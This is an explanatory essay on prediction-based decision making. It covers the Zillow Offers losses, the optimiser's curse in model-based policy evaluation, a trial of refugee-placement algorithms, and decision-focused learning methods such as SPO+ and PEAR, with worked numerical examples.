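The argument also makes some real results harder to interpret. Epic, an American supplier of medical software, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 study measured 0.63. Wang and colleagues treat this as a failure of prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention that a low AUC may be partly due to doctors successfully treating patients after a warning. The AUC alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and a randomised trial comparing hospitals with and without the model would provide much better evidence.

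Self-fulfilling rules can also persist after the facts have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that withholds a machine that adds oxygen to the blood from patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the machine improves, nobody discovers that these patients would now benefit, because none of them receives it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced and looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast, but this helps only where such patients exist.

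### Zillow's houses

Zillow Offers, through which Zillow bought, renovated and resold homes, is a well-known business failure of decisions based on predictions. Zillow (2021) announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. The Homes segment had lost $422 million before tax in three months, including a write-down of about $304 million because Zillow had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter.

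Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, so the write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought. Zillow reported that the segment lost $881 million over the full year. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) adds that the company lost an average of $25,000 on each home it sold, before interest, but sold the homes faster and at much smaller losses than it had forecast.

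Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. Yaron Singer, speaking as an outsider on *What's Your Problem*, attributed the problem to training data that predated the pandemic. The housing economist Ali Wolf similarly said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models".

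A changed market probably contributed a lot to the losses, but Singer's explanation is incomplete. House prices had soared during the pandemic, so a predictor fitted to the earlier market would have produced bids that were too low, not too high. The losses are more consistent with a forecast, by the predictor or by managers, that the boom would continue at the same pace.

Another explanation is that sellers accept mainly the offers that are too high. Suppose Zillow's offers equal the true value of each home plus a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20,000. If owners know the true value and sell only when the offer exceeds it, Zillow overpays by about $16,000 on average for the homes it buys, even though its predictions are unbiased across all homes. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions. If Zillow lowers every offer by $20,000, owners accept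 only the 16% or so of offers with errors above $20,000, and Zillow still overpays by about $10,500 on average.

Real owners don't know the exact value of their homes, and some will take less for a quick and certain sale, so the true effect is smaller. The effect is also present in good times, so it can't by itself explain why the losses grew so suddenly. The segment lost about $118 million in the first six months of 2021 and $422 million in the next three. Growth explains only part of the increase, because those three months accounted for 44% of the nine-month revenue but 78% of the loss.

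The two explanations may both contribute. Prediction errors are larger in a turbulent market, and the overpayment from accepted offers grows in proportion to them. But Zillow's published results don't include the comparison of accepted and rejected offers that would test this.

Zillow also reported that it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell homes quickly enough, which left it exposed to price changes for longer. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as saying that the scale needed for consistent profits would have required too much capital. A more patient or better-funded owner might have survived the same errors. The case shows how expensive decisions based on price predictions can be, but it is weak evidence that any one mechanism caused the failure.

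### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues extend the criticism to a whole category of systems. By "predictive optimization" they mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person on the strength of the prediction. They searched 387 news reports, papers and other documents, found 47 possible examples and studied eight with serious consequences. In four of them, the gap between predicting and acting is easy to see:

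| System | What it predicts | Decision | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-arrest or failure to appear in court | Release before trial, or the amount of bail | Higher bail can make reoffending more likely |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeated referrals to child welfare | Whether to investigate a family | Closer scrutiny makes a child's removal more likely |
| ImpactPro | Healthcare costs | Who gets extra medical support | Costs understate the needs of people with poor access to care |
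| Navigate | Dropping out of college | Who gets extra help | Help can't change some students' reasons for leaving |

The other four concern hiring, lending, life insurance and the risk of suicide.

Wang and colleagues list the gap between prediction and intervention as one of seven flaws in systems that base decisions on predictions. Such a system may also predict a poor substitute for what people care about, or suffer from distribution shift. Social outcomes are also hard to predict. The system may make more errors for some groups than for others, leave people no practical way to contest a decision, and reward those who learn to game it. Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show how the systems avoid these flaws.

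The argument is strongest as a reason to demand evidence that a decision helps. Developers usually advertise accuracy, which doesn't show this. A prediction can even distract from a better action. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced the number who failed to appear, with no need to predict who would.

The argument by Wang and colleagues is less secure as a verdict on the whole category. They chose eight consequential systems, not a random sample, and had only partial or circumstantial evidence for more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw. A list of flaws also can't show that a system is worse than what it replaces. They grant that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that fixed rules are often crude and untested.

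The best reply therefore compares the system with the people who would otherwise decide. In 2018, Kleinberg and a different group of co-authors made this comparison for bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut crime by up to about 25% with the same number in jail, or cut the jail population by up to about 42% with no more crime. These figures come from a simulation. The records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to infer this, partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

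Bail decisions are also unusually well suited to prediction. Jail largely prevents defendants from committing crimes outside, so the remaining task is to predict how they would behave if released. The decision to release or detain is therefore closer to the umbrella example than to the tutoring one. However, detention may affect later behaviour, and the simulation assumes that judges would follow the ranking. The same reasoning doesn't support using a risk score to set the amount of bail, choose a treatment or price a loan, because the size of the action's effect is unknown in those cases.

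## Why a pipeline can pass its tests and still choose badly

Old records usually show outcomes only for the actions people took, as in the bail study, so a held-out test can check a predictor only on those actions.

Suppose a job centre sent 950 of its last 1,000 clients to a training course and 50 to a work placement. A predictor gives the right chance of finding work after the course but overstates the chance after a placement by 20 percentage points. Its average error on held-out clients is one point, because only one client in twenty went to a placement. If the optimiser sends everyone to a placement, the average error becomes 20 points. The test result was correct, but only for the old mix of decisions. A larger test set with the same mix would only measure the one-point error more precisely.

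### Filling in missing outcomes with a model

The value of a policy is the average outcome if everyone receives the action it recommends. Model-based evaluation estimates this value by using a learned model to predict the outcomes that nobody observed. If Q̂(x, a) is the predicted outcome of action a for a person with characteristics x, and π(x) is the action the policy recommends, the estimate is the average of Q̂(x, π(x)) over everyone in the records.

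This estimate is off by the average prediction error on the recommended actions, and the optimiser's curse tends to make it too high. The job centre's manager would expect 20 points more from the new policy than it delivers, and would expect a large improvement even if courses and placements worked equally well.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined how common this practice is. ("Winner's curse" is their name for the same bias.) They searched the journal *Management Science* by keyword for 2015 to 2024 and found 875 papers. They used the language model GPT-5.2 to screen the titles and abstracts, then read the 111 papers that remained. In 55 of these, the authors had estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement that they couldn't observe directly.

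Of the 55 papers, 53 relied on model-based evaluation. Of these, 35 evaluated the policy with the same model used to choose it, and the other 18 used a model of the same family. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimisation. The survey covers one journal and selects papers whose abstracts claim a gain, so it is weak evidence about practice elsewhere. It also doesn't show that the 53 reported gains are wrong, because the true gains are unknown.

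### Four reasons for trusting the model

Many of the papers gave no reason for trusting the estimate. Bastani and colleagues sort the reasons they did find into four kinds:

- The predictor is accurate on held-out cases, changes little when retrained on other samples, and is well calibrated. Accuracy was the most common defence, with 25 papers.
- Past actions were random, so the people who received one action resembled those who received another.
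- The model family is rich enough to include the true relationship.
- The analyst used sample splitting, which means choosing the policy with one part of the data and evaluating it with a model trained on another part. Four papers did this.

Sample splitting removes the part of the curse that comes from chance, as cross-fitting did in the comparison of two treatments, but it can't remove an error that the evaluating model shares with the model behind the policy. The checks still sound convincing together, because if the evaluating model's errors average zero for every kind of person and every action, and the policy comes from different data, it seems that the policy can't have selected actions for that model's errors.

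Models fitted to separate samples share errors when they have the same wrong form. Suppose a drug's benefit rises steadily with the dose up to 99% of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted to unlimited data from random doses has a typical error of only 6% of the peak benefit. The line's highest prediction is at the maximum dose, where it predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit but the true benefit is zero. Fitting a line to a second sample of this kind would give the same line and therefore the same error.

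This example violates the third condition because the true relationship is not linear. Bastani and colleagues therefore built another example in which all four conditions hold.

### A model that meets all four conditions

Here is a numerical example of their construction. An agency places refugees in city A or city B. Each refugee has a skill score x, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and will earn the average plus 10x, plus a little random noise, regardless of city. In the past, a lottery sent 999 of every 1,000 refugees to B.

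The agency fits a regression with one coefficient for the effect of skill everywhere and another for any extra effect of skill in B. (A third coefficient, for B itself, comes out near zero.) The true values of the first two are 10 and 0. But nearly all the data come from B, where only the sum of these two coefficients matters, so values of 5 and 5 fit almost as well.

To keep such poorly determined coefficients from varying widely, the agency uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 100 for the true values and 50 when both coefficients are 5. With a penalty of suitable strength, both estimates come out close to 5.

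The model now correctly predicts 10x in B but wrongly predicts 5x in A. For a refugee with a score of 1, it predicts 10 in B and 5 in A, so the policy recommends B. For a score of −1, it predicts −10 in B and −5 in A, so the policy recommends A. Model-based evaluation puts the average gain at about 2. But both cities are equally good for everyone, so the true gain and the regret are both zero. The harm would come from a costly reorganisation that seemed justified by the predicted gain.

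All four conditions hold. The model explains about 99% of the variation in held-out earnings, and its predictions are calibrated on that data. A lottery determined the past assignments. The model family includes the true coefficients. A second model trained on fresh data also gives 5 and 5, because the split comes mainly from the penalty rather than chance. Sample splitting therefore reproduces the false gain.

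Bastani and colleagues prove that the prediction error in such a problem can shrink to zero as the dataset grows, while the false gain stays above a fixed amount, about 1.3 in this example. In their proof, the share of refugees sent to A also shrinks as the dataset grows. If the share stayed fixed and the penalty faded, more data would eventually correct the model.

A more careful test would also expose this particular error, because the predictions for refugees who went to A are typically wrong by about 5, far more than the noise. An analyst could easily check this with two cities and one characteristic, but dozens of cities and many characteristics create too many rare combinations to check one by one, and an optimiser may choose any of them.

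### Reported gains where none were possible

Refugee placement is also a real use of the pipeline. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and co-authors proposed predicting each refugee's chance of employment in every available location, then having an optimiser assign refugees to locations to maximise the predicted number of jobs without exceeding any location's capacity. Ahani and co-authors proposed a similar system in 2021. Both groups used model-based evaluation, and the published gains in employment ranged from 22% to 75%, according to Bastani and colleagues.

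Bastani and colleagues tested the method on simulated refugees whose characteristics followed the published American figures. Each refugee's chance of a job was the average of a personal score and a location score, which rules out any gain from better matching. Suppose two refugees have scores of 60% and 20%, and two locations with one place each have scores of 50% and 10%. Sending the refugee with the higher score to the location with the higher score gives chances of 55% and 15%, and swapping them gives 35% and 35%. The expected number of jobs is 0.7 either way.

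In each run, the researchers trained a predictor on 33,000 refugees, used it to place another 1,000 across 43 locations, and compared the predicted employment rate with the actual one. Boosted decision trees, which the 2018 study used, gave a false gain of around 60%. The other two models, a penalised regression and a random forest designed to reduce bias, gave moderate false gains.

Ahani and co-authors had checked their estimates with models retrained on random resamples of the data. In the simulation, this check left the regression's false gain at least as large as before. It reduced the false gain for boosted trees, though not to a harmless level, and nearly eliminated it for the forest. Bastani and colleagues warn against concluding that forests are safe, because forests produced large errors in other versions of the simulation.

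Bastani and colleagues attribute the extreme 60% figure for boosted trees to the instability of those models, which fit the first justification least well. The size of the false gain probably also depends on how the analyst tunes the trees. The study shows that the method can report a gain as large as the published ones when the true gain is zero, but, as Bastani and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the published policies are ineffective.

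### Counting only the outcomes that happened

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) evaluates a policy without a model of the outcomes. Suppose coin flips assigned 1,000 job seekers to the course or the placement, and a new policy recommends the course for 600 of them and the placement for 400. The assignment matched the policy's recommendation for about half of each group, or about 500 people in total. Their outcomes can be used to estimate what the policy would have achieved, because the coin flips did not depend on anyone's prospects. If 175 of 500 found work, the estimated employment rate under the policy is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 39%.

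If a lottery had instead favoured the course nine to one, it would have agreed with the policy for about 540 of the 600 people and only 40 of the 400. To restore the balance, IPW gives each person a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability of the action that the person received. Each of the 40 then counts as ten people, and each of the 540 as about 1.1. With Y for the outcome, the estimate is

(sum of Y/p over the people for whom lottery and policy agree) / (sum of 1/p over the same people).

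The method needs several assumptions. As in the hospital examples, the records must include every factor that influenced both the action and the outcome (unless the analyst knows the probability of each action), and every recommended action must have had some chance of being given to that kind of person. One person's outcome must not depend on what others receive. The policy must also be chosen using different data from those used to evaluate it, or the estimate is subject to the ordinary optimiser's curse.

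Even when all this holds, the estimate can be too imprecise to use. If 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have been sent to the location the policy would choose. If about a third of those 23 were employed, the confidence interval would extend about 19 percentage points in each direction. Narrowing that to 2 points would require data on more than 90,000 refugees.

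Bastani and colleagues call the difficult cases "medium data", where there are enough records to train a model that looks accurate but too few for IPW to show that it is wrong. Refugee placement is one of these cases, with about 30,000 records and dozens of locations.

Doubly robust estimates combine the two approaches. They start with the model's predictions for the recommended actions and correct them using the errors observed where the past action agreed with the policy. In the coin example, suppose the model predicts that 45% of all 1,000 people would find work under the policy. For the 500 whose outcomes are known, it predicted 46%, but only 35% found work. The model was 11 points too high for these 500, so the estimate becomes 45 − 11 = 34%. This is one point below the IPW estimate because the 500 had slightly better prospects than the whole group.

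The method has this name because, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the probabilities or the model's predictions are right. When the probabilities are known and the model comes from separate data, even a very bad model causes no bias and only makes the estimate less precise. A good model makes the estimate more precise than IPW, but a few people with very large weights can still dominate the correction. The other assumptions of IPW still apply.

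### What remains of the refugee gains

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both groups before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) by re-evaluating the American results with IPW and doubly robust estimates. They first used the data, models and assignments from 2018, then a newer type of model on all of one agency's 2016 placements. About 34% of the refugees in each dataset had found work. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

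| Method | 2018 study | All 2016 placements |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Doubly robust, with weights from the actual rate of agreement in each location | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

The reply repeats the analysis with other choices, such as merging small locations or estimating the assignment probabilities from refugees' characteristics. In all ten versions, every method gives a positive gain. The IPW estimates range from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and their intervals exclude zero in six versions. The ten versions reuse the same two datasets, so they aren't independent confirmations.

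A gain of roughly ten points is plausible, and the 2018 figure was probably not an illusion like the one in the simulation. But the intervals are too wide to establish the size of the gain, and some include zero. They also depend on the agency having placed these refugees without regard to their job prospects, which the researchers infer from checks of the data and conversations with the agency.

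Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models may have avoided the curse because both types pull extreme predictions towards the average, much as shrinkage does, and so may understate how much a good match helps. A penalty with the same effect created the false gain in the two-city example. Such a penalty can make an estimate too high or too low, depending on the problem, and the model's overall accuracy doesn't show which.

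### Correcting the estimate with a formula

In some problems no outcomes are missing. A bakery that knows how many loaves its customers wanted each day can calculate what any amount of baking would have cost. But if it uses the same days' data to choose an amount and to estimate that amount's cost, the estimate will be too optimistic. The *Optimizer's Information Criterion* corrects this bias with a formula.

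Suppose the bakery's daily loss is the square of the difference between the loaves it bakes and the loaves customers want. Daily demand has a variance of 100, and the bakery has ten days of records. Baking the average demand from those ten days gives the lowest average loss on them. On average, the daily loss from baking that amount is 90 on the recorded days but 110 on new days.

For each recorded day, the criterion multiplies two quantities: how far that day's demand shifted the chosen amount towards itself, and how quickly such a shift reduces that day's loss. The correction is the sum of these products divided by the square of the number of days. In this example it averages 18, which raises the estimate from 90 to 108. The small remaining bias shrinks faster than the original bias as more days are recorded.

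Cross-validation is the usual alternative. The analyst sets aside part of the data, chooses a decision using the rest, tests it on the part set aside, and repeats this for every part. For the bakery, setting aside one day at a time gives an estimate of about 111, and setting aside two gives 112.5. These estimates are slightly too high because each decision is based on fewer than ten days of data. Setting aside one case at a time also requires a new optimisation for every case, while the criterion needs only one.

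In a simulated portfolio problem with ten assets and 50 observations, the true bias of the basic method was 0.091. The criterion estimated it at 0.096 and five-part cross-validation at 0.116. Ten-part cross-validation was closer to the true bias than the criterion was for two of the five decision rules tested.

The formula assumes that the loss from any decision can be calculated from the records, that the cases are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones, and that the decision changes smoothly with the fitted parameters. Shortest-path problems fail the last condition, because a small change in the parameters can abruptly switch the best route. Other corrections exist for linear problems. The criterion isn't yet practical for large neural networks. Above all, it can't supply missing outcomes, so it wouldn't help the job centre.

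### Trying the policy

Researchers can observe the missing outcomes directly in a field trial. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, report what they believe to be the first such trial of refugee matching. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly assigned about 2,000 cases (individuals or families) to one of two methods for recommending one of the 26 cantons, either the algorithm or the usual random draw.

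The placement officers followed 97% of the recommendations, and neither they nor the refugees knew which method had produced each one. The groups had separate but identical sets of places, so any improvement had to come from better matching of people to cantons, not from sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

Refugees in the control group worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. The algorithm raised this share by 2.2 percentage points (confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33). The gain was 3.9 points (1.1 to 6.7) for refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, but those placed in 2020 and 2021 had no detectable gain.

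The likely explanation is distribution shift, since the first models were trained on labour-market data from before the pandemic. The researchers had warned of this in their analysis plan, but they hadn't planned the comparison between years. The evidence for a difference is also only moderate, with a p-value of 0.039 or 0.070 depending on the adjustment for refugees' characteristics.

The trial also offers a rare check on model-based evaluation. The 2018 study had predicted that matching would raise third-year employment in Switzerland from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 percentage points. In the trial, the gain after 36 months was 4.6 points (0.8 to 8.5), less than half as much. The optimiser's curse may have contributed to the shortfall, but the comparison can't show whether it did, because the trial's system faced constraints that the 2018 system did not. It had to spread each nationality across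 the cantons, place people as they arrived and work with less information about them.

A fairer comparison uses the model's predictions for the placements made in the trial. For 2022 and 2023, it predicted a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months worked, slightly less than the 3.9 that followed. It also predicted a gain for 2020 and 2021, but no gain was detectable. The records available in early 2020 could not have shown that the labour market was about to change.

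A trial doesn't need a correct model or complete records, but it has its own assumptions and drawbacks. The two groups must not affect each other. Each group had separate places, so they didn't compete for cantons, but refugees in both groups could still compete for the same jobs. The result also applies only to the conditions of the trial, because a system that placed every refugee might change local labour markets. Trials can also be slow, and the three-year outcomes of the last refugees in this one weren't known until mid-2026. Bansak and colleagues, who developed the system, kept its basic design fixed throughout the trial, so the results describe an early version that newer methods have since surpassed.

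## Training the predictor for the decision

Trials and reweighted estimates test a pipeline's decisions after the predictor is trained. Decision-focused learning trains the predictor to lower the regret of the resulting decisions instead of the prediction error.

### Accuracy and decision quality as training goals

Suppose two routes take 30 and 31 minutes. A predictor that estimates 40 and 41 minutes ranks the routes correctly, while a more accurate predictor that estimates 31 and 30 ranks them in the wrong order. A developer who compares the two predictors by held-out test error will keep the more accurate one.

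As *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) points out, ordinary training weights all errors alike, regardless of how they affect the decision. This would be harmless if the model could get every prediction right. But a model that is too simple for the data will make some errors, and ordinary training minimizes their total, even if that leaves errors where the choice between routes is close.

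### When the average is the wrong thing to predict

Even a perfect forecast of the average can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a shop orders newspapers every morning. Demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each missed sale costs the shop 4, and each unsold copy costs 1.

If the shop orders 100 copies, one more would sell about half the time. It would save 4 × 0.5 = 2 on average and waste 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so it is worth ordering. The shop should keep adding copies until the chance of selling the last one falls to 20%, where the average saving and waste are both 0.8. That happens at about 117 copies. Ordering 117 costs the shop about 28 a day on average, while ordering 100 costs about 40.

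Liu uses this "newsvendor" problem to show when the average is not enough. The average is enough when a plan's cost is proportional to the unknown quantity, as with travel times. Here the cost falls as demand rises toward the order and then rises once demand passes it, so the shop needs to know the level that exceeds demand 80% of the time.

If the shop trains a predictor to minimize its own costs and orders the number it outputs, the output will settle near 117. This is a worse forecast of demand than 100, with a mean absolute error of about 21 copies instead of 16. The shop could also keep the two stages and train the predictor to estimate the 80% level, but someone must first work out that this is the right target.

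### Quantities that belong together

Cameron, Hartford and colleagues studied a related loss of information in *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021). They assumed unlimited data and perfect predictions of every average, so that any remaining regret had to come from the choice of what to predict.

Suppose a delivery company is choosing a site for its depot. On dry days customers order 10 parcels, and each takes 20 minutes to deliver from a site in the city. On rainy days, which are equally common, they order 30 parcels, and each takes 40 minutes. One model correctly predicts that the daily number of parcels averages 20, and another that the delivery time per parcel, averaged over days, is 30 minutes. The optimiser multiplies these to get 600 minutes of driving a day. The true average is (200 + 1,200) / 2 = 700, because deliveries take longer on the days with more orders. A site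 beside the freeway, where each parcel always takes 32 minutes, would average 640 minutes a day, but the optimiser picks the city site because it compares 640 with 600 instead of 700.

If rain reduced orders instead, with 30 parcels on dry days and 10 on rainy ones, the city site would need 500 minutes, not the predicted 600. The prediction would be just as wrong, but the optimiser would still pick the better site. Cameron and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation with 20 customers and 20 possible sites. Two-stage training did increasingly worse than decision-focused training as demand and travel time became more positively correlated, but a negative correlation made little difference.

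To prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, Cameron and colleagues use pairs of quantities in which one or the other is zero in every case, so their product is always zero, but both have a positive average. The optimiser avoids these options, although they add nothing to the total it is minimising, and always chooses an alternative that does.

Two-stage training has no disadvantage if the objective adds the predicted quantities instead of multiplying them, or if the quantities are independent once the predictor's inputs are known. Adding the weather to the inputs would therefore solve the depot problem, as would predicting the product, total driving time, directly. The simulation used direct prediction of the product as its benchmark for the best possible decision, and decision-focused training only matched it. The result therefore supports choosing the right target more strongly than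 it supports adopting a new training method.

Cameron and colleagues found published applications that multiply separate predictions in bus planning, ride sharing, supply chains and facility siting. They couldn't obtain the raw data for any of them, so it is unknown how much these applications lose by doing this.

### Why regret gives no direction for training

The obvious way to train for decisions is to use regret as the loss, the quantity that training minimises. But most training uses gradient descent, which requires calculating how the loss changes when each model parameter changes slightly.

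The predictor that gives 31 and 30 minutes for routes that take 30 and 31 has a regret of 1 minute. Lowering the first prediction to 30.9 doesn't change this, because the optimiser still picks the second route. The regret changes only when the two predictions cross, and then it drops to 0. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the crossing. The same is true of every linear problem, because the best plan jumps from one corner of the feasible region to another.

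*PolyStepOR* (2026) avoids gradients by trying changes large enough to alter the decision and recording the objective value of each new decision. Each trial requires running the optimiser again, so the method limits the directions it searches. Most other methods replace regret with a loss that has a useful gradient.

### Deriving the SPO+ loss

The best-known replacement comes from Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. Let c be the list of true costs, such as the times of all road segments, and ĉ the list of predicted costs. A plan w is a list of amounts, and c·w is its total cost. Let w(c) be the best plan when the costs are c, and let z(c) = c·w(c) be its cost. The optimiser chooses w(ĉ), so the regret is

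c·w(ĉ) − z(c).

Three steps turn this into a loss with a slope.

1. Subtract 2ĉ·w(ĉ) and add it back. Since ĉ·w(ĉ) is z(ĉ), the regret equals (c − 2ĉ)·w(ĉ) + 2z(ĉ) − z(c).
2. The plan w(ĉ) is only one of the possible plans, so the first term is at most the largest value that (c − 2ĉ)·w takes for any possible plan w.
3. The plan w(c) is also possible, and no plan costs less than z(ĉ) at the predicted costs, so z(ĉ) is at most ĉ·w(c).

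Together these show that the regret is never more than

max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w(c) − z(c),

which is the SPO+ loss. For a fixed plan w, the first term changes in a straight line as the predictions change. The largest of many straight lines is convex, so the whole loss is convex in the predictions.

*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

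(2ĉ − c)·w(c) − min over w of (2ĉ − c)·w.

The costs 2ĉ − c are the true costs plus twice the prediction error. The loss is therefore the regret of the truly best plan in an imaginary case where every prediction error is doubled and the resulting costs are real. For the two routes of 30 and 31 minutes, it takes these values:

| Predicted times | Costs with doubled errors | Regret | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
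| 31 and 30 | 32 and 29 | 1 | 3 |
| 30.9 and 30 | 31.8 and 29 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 30.4 and 30.6 | 30.8 and 30.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 40 and 41 | 50 and 51 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the second, the regret stays the same but the SPO+ loss falls, so gradient descent can make progress. In the third row the choice is already right, but the loss stays positive until the predicted gap between the routes is at least half the true gap, which leaves a safety margin.

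Each training step lowers the predicted costs of segments on the truly best route and raises those on the route that would look best if the prediction errors were doubled. The predicted costs of segments that the two routes share don't change. With only two classes to choose from, SPO+ is the same as the hinge loss, used for decades in support vector machines, a standard type of classifier.

Replacing the factor of 2 with another positive number would only rescale the predictions. With 2, the predictions that minimise the average loss are the true average costs, provided that the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their averages and that a single plan is best at those averages. Under similar conditions, *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) derives limits on the regret of a predictor whose SPO+ loss is close to the minimum.

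Elmachtoub and Grigas warn that SPO+ can favour the wrong plan when the symmetry is missing. Traffic is a likely case, because long delays are more common than equally large savings. Suppose one route always takes 30 minutes, and another takes 25 minutes on four days out of five and 60 on the fifth, which averages 32. The average SPO+ loss is lowest when the second route's predicted time is 2.5 minutes below the first's, so the optimiser chooses the second route even though it is slower on average. Ordinary training on squared error predicts 30 and 32 minutes, so the optimiser correctly chooses the first route.

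### Smoothed optimisers and learned losses

A second group of methods changes the optimiser during training so that its plan shifts gradually as the predictions change. One method adds a small quadratic penalty on extreme plans. Suppose the optimiser may split traffic between the two routes, with a penalty equal to the sum of the squared shares. It sends 25% of the cars down the first route when the predicted times are 31 and 30 minutes, and 27.5% when they are 30.9 and 30. The average true time falls from 30.75 to 30.725 minutes, so training can adjust the predictor in the direction that reduces it.

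But if the predictions in this example differ by more than 2 minutes, all the cars take one route and the slope is zero again. Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026) note in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* that such flat regions can be large. One answer is to keep the smoothed optimiser but train on SPO+ or a similar loss instead of regret.

Random noise has a similar smoothing effect. If the training algorithm adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference between the two predictions, the optimiser picks the faster route 16% of the time when the predictions are 31 and 30, and 18% of the time when they are 30.9 and 30. Estimating such small changes takes many runs of the optimiser.

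Learned losses do most of this work before the predictor is trained. For each training record, the method Liu calls "locally optimized decision losses" runs the optimiser on many slightly wrong predictions, records the regrets and fits a simple convex function to them. The predictor then trains on these functions without calling the optimiser again. A later version, "efficient global losses", learns to produce the functions from each record's inputs, so information from one record can be used for others.

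Zheng and colleagues replace the optimiser with a neural network. They first train the network to produce good routes from known travel times, then freeze it and train the predictor through it. The network's output changes smoothly with its input, so gradients are available. However, the network's own mistakes become part of the training signal, a disadvantage Liu points out for learned optimisers in general.

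### Removing the errors that don't matter

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) showed in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* that the gradient of regret, when it exists, is the prediction error without its components in directions in which the decision can't move.

Suppose a company divides a fixed number of working hours among three projects. Each project has a predicted cost per hour, plus a known cost that grows with the square of its hours. The predictions are too high by 6, 3 and 0. Because the total number of hours is fixed, an error common to all three predictions doesn't change the allocation. Subtracting the average error of 3 leaves 3, 0 and −3. If the quadratic costs all have a curvature of 1, these three values are the gradient of regret.

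If the third project already gets no hours and can't get fewer, small changes in the predictions move hours only between the first two projects, and the gradient becomes 1.5, −1.5 and 0. Training on squared error would use the full errors of 6, 3 and 0 in both cases, so part of the training would go toward reducing errors that don't affect the plan.

Lee and colleagues prove that the gradient is P(ĉ − c) if the objective is strictly convex and slight changes in the predictions don't change which constraints are binding. The matrix P first scales the error ĉ − c by the inverse of the objective's curvature, because the plan moves further where the objective curves less. It then projects the result onto the directions in which the binding constraints let the plan move.

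The result also explains the flat stretches in linear problems. At a corner, the constraints leave no direction open, so the projected error is zero. For these problems, Lee and colleagues use a method called PEAR, which adds a small quadratic term and restores some of the error that the projection removed. PEAR therefore trains the predictor partly for decisions and partly for accuracy.

### Benchmark results

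Lee and colleagues compared PEAR with other methods on two artificial tasks. In the first, the optimiser looked for the shortest path through a grid with 40 links. In the second, it chose from 100 items of unknown value to fill a knapsack of limited capacity. Each method trained a linear predictor on 1,000 records. The true costs and values were polynomial functions of the inputs, and the linear model became less suitable as the polynomial's degree increased. The table gives the regret as a percentage of the best possible total, averaged over five runs.

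| Task | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, degree 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Shortest path, degree 8 | 15.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Knapsack, degree 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Knapsack, degree 8 | 2.29 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

On a 100-minute trip, PEAR would save about two seconds over ordinary training at degree 2 and about 11 minutes at degree 8. Nearly all the benefit arises because the model has the wrong form. When Lee and colleagues also multiplied the costs at degree 8 by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, regret on the shortest-path task was 20.7% for ordinary training, 10.5% for SPO+ and 10.4% for PEAR.

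*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for a transportation problem. It compares ordinary SPO+ with a variant trained for an optimiser that allows for errors, using that kind of optimiser with both. The variant had a higher prediction error, but it led to better decisions when the true relationship was nonlinear and about equally good ones when it was linear.

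The evidence from real data is less certain. Lee and colleagues used predicted returns to choose portfolios from 100 large American companies, with data from 2010 to 2024. Regret was 90.8% with ordinary training and 85.4% with PEAR, so both missed most of the gain possible with perfect foresight. PEAR raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.92 to 1.44, but its ratio had a spread of 0.47 across only five runs. Returns are noisy, so a test on one market and period is weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

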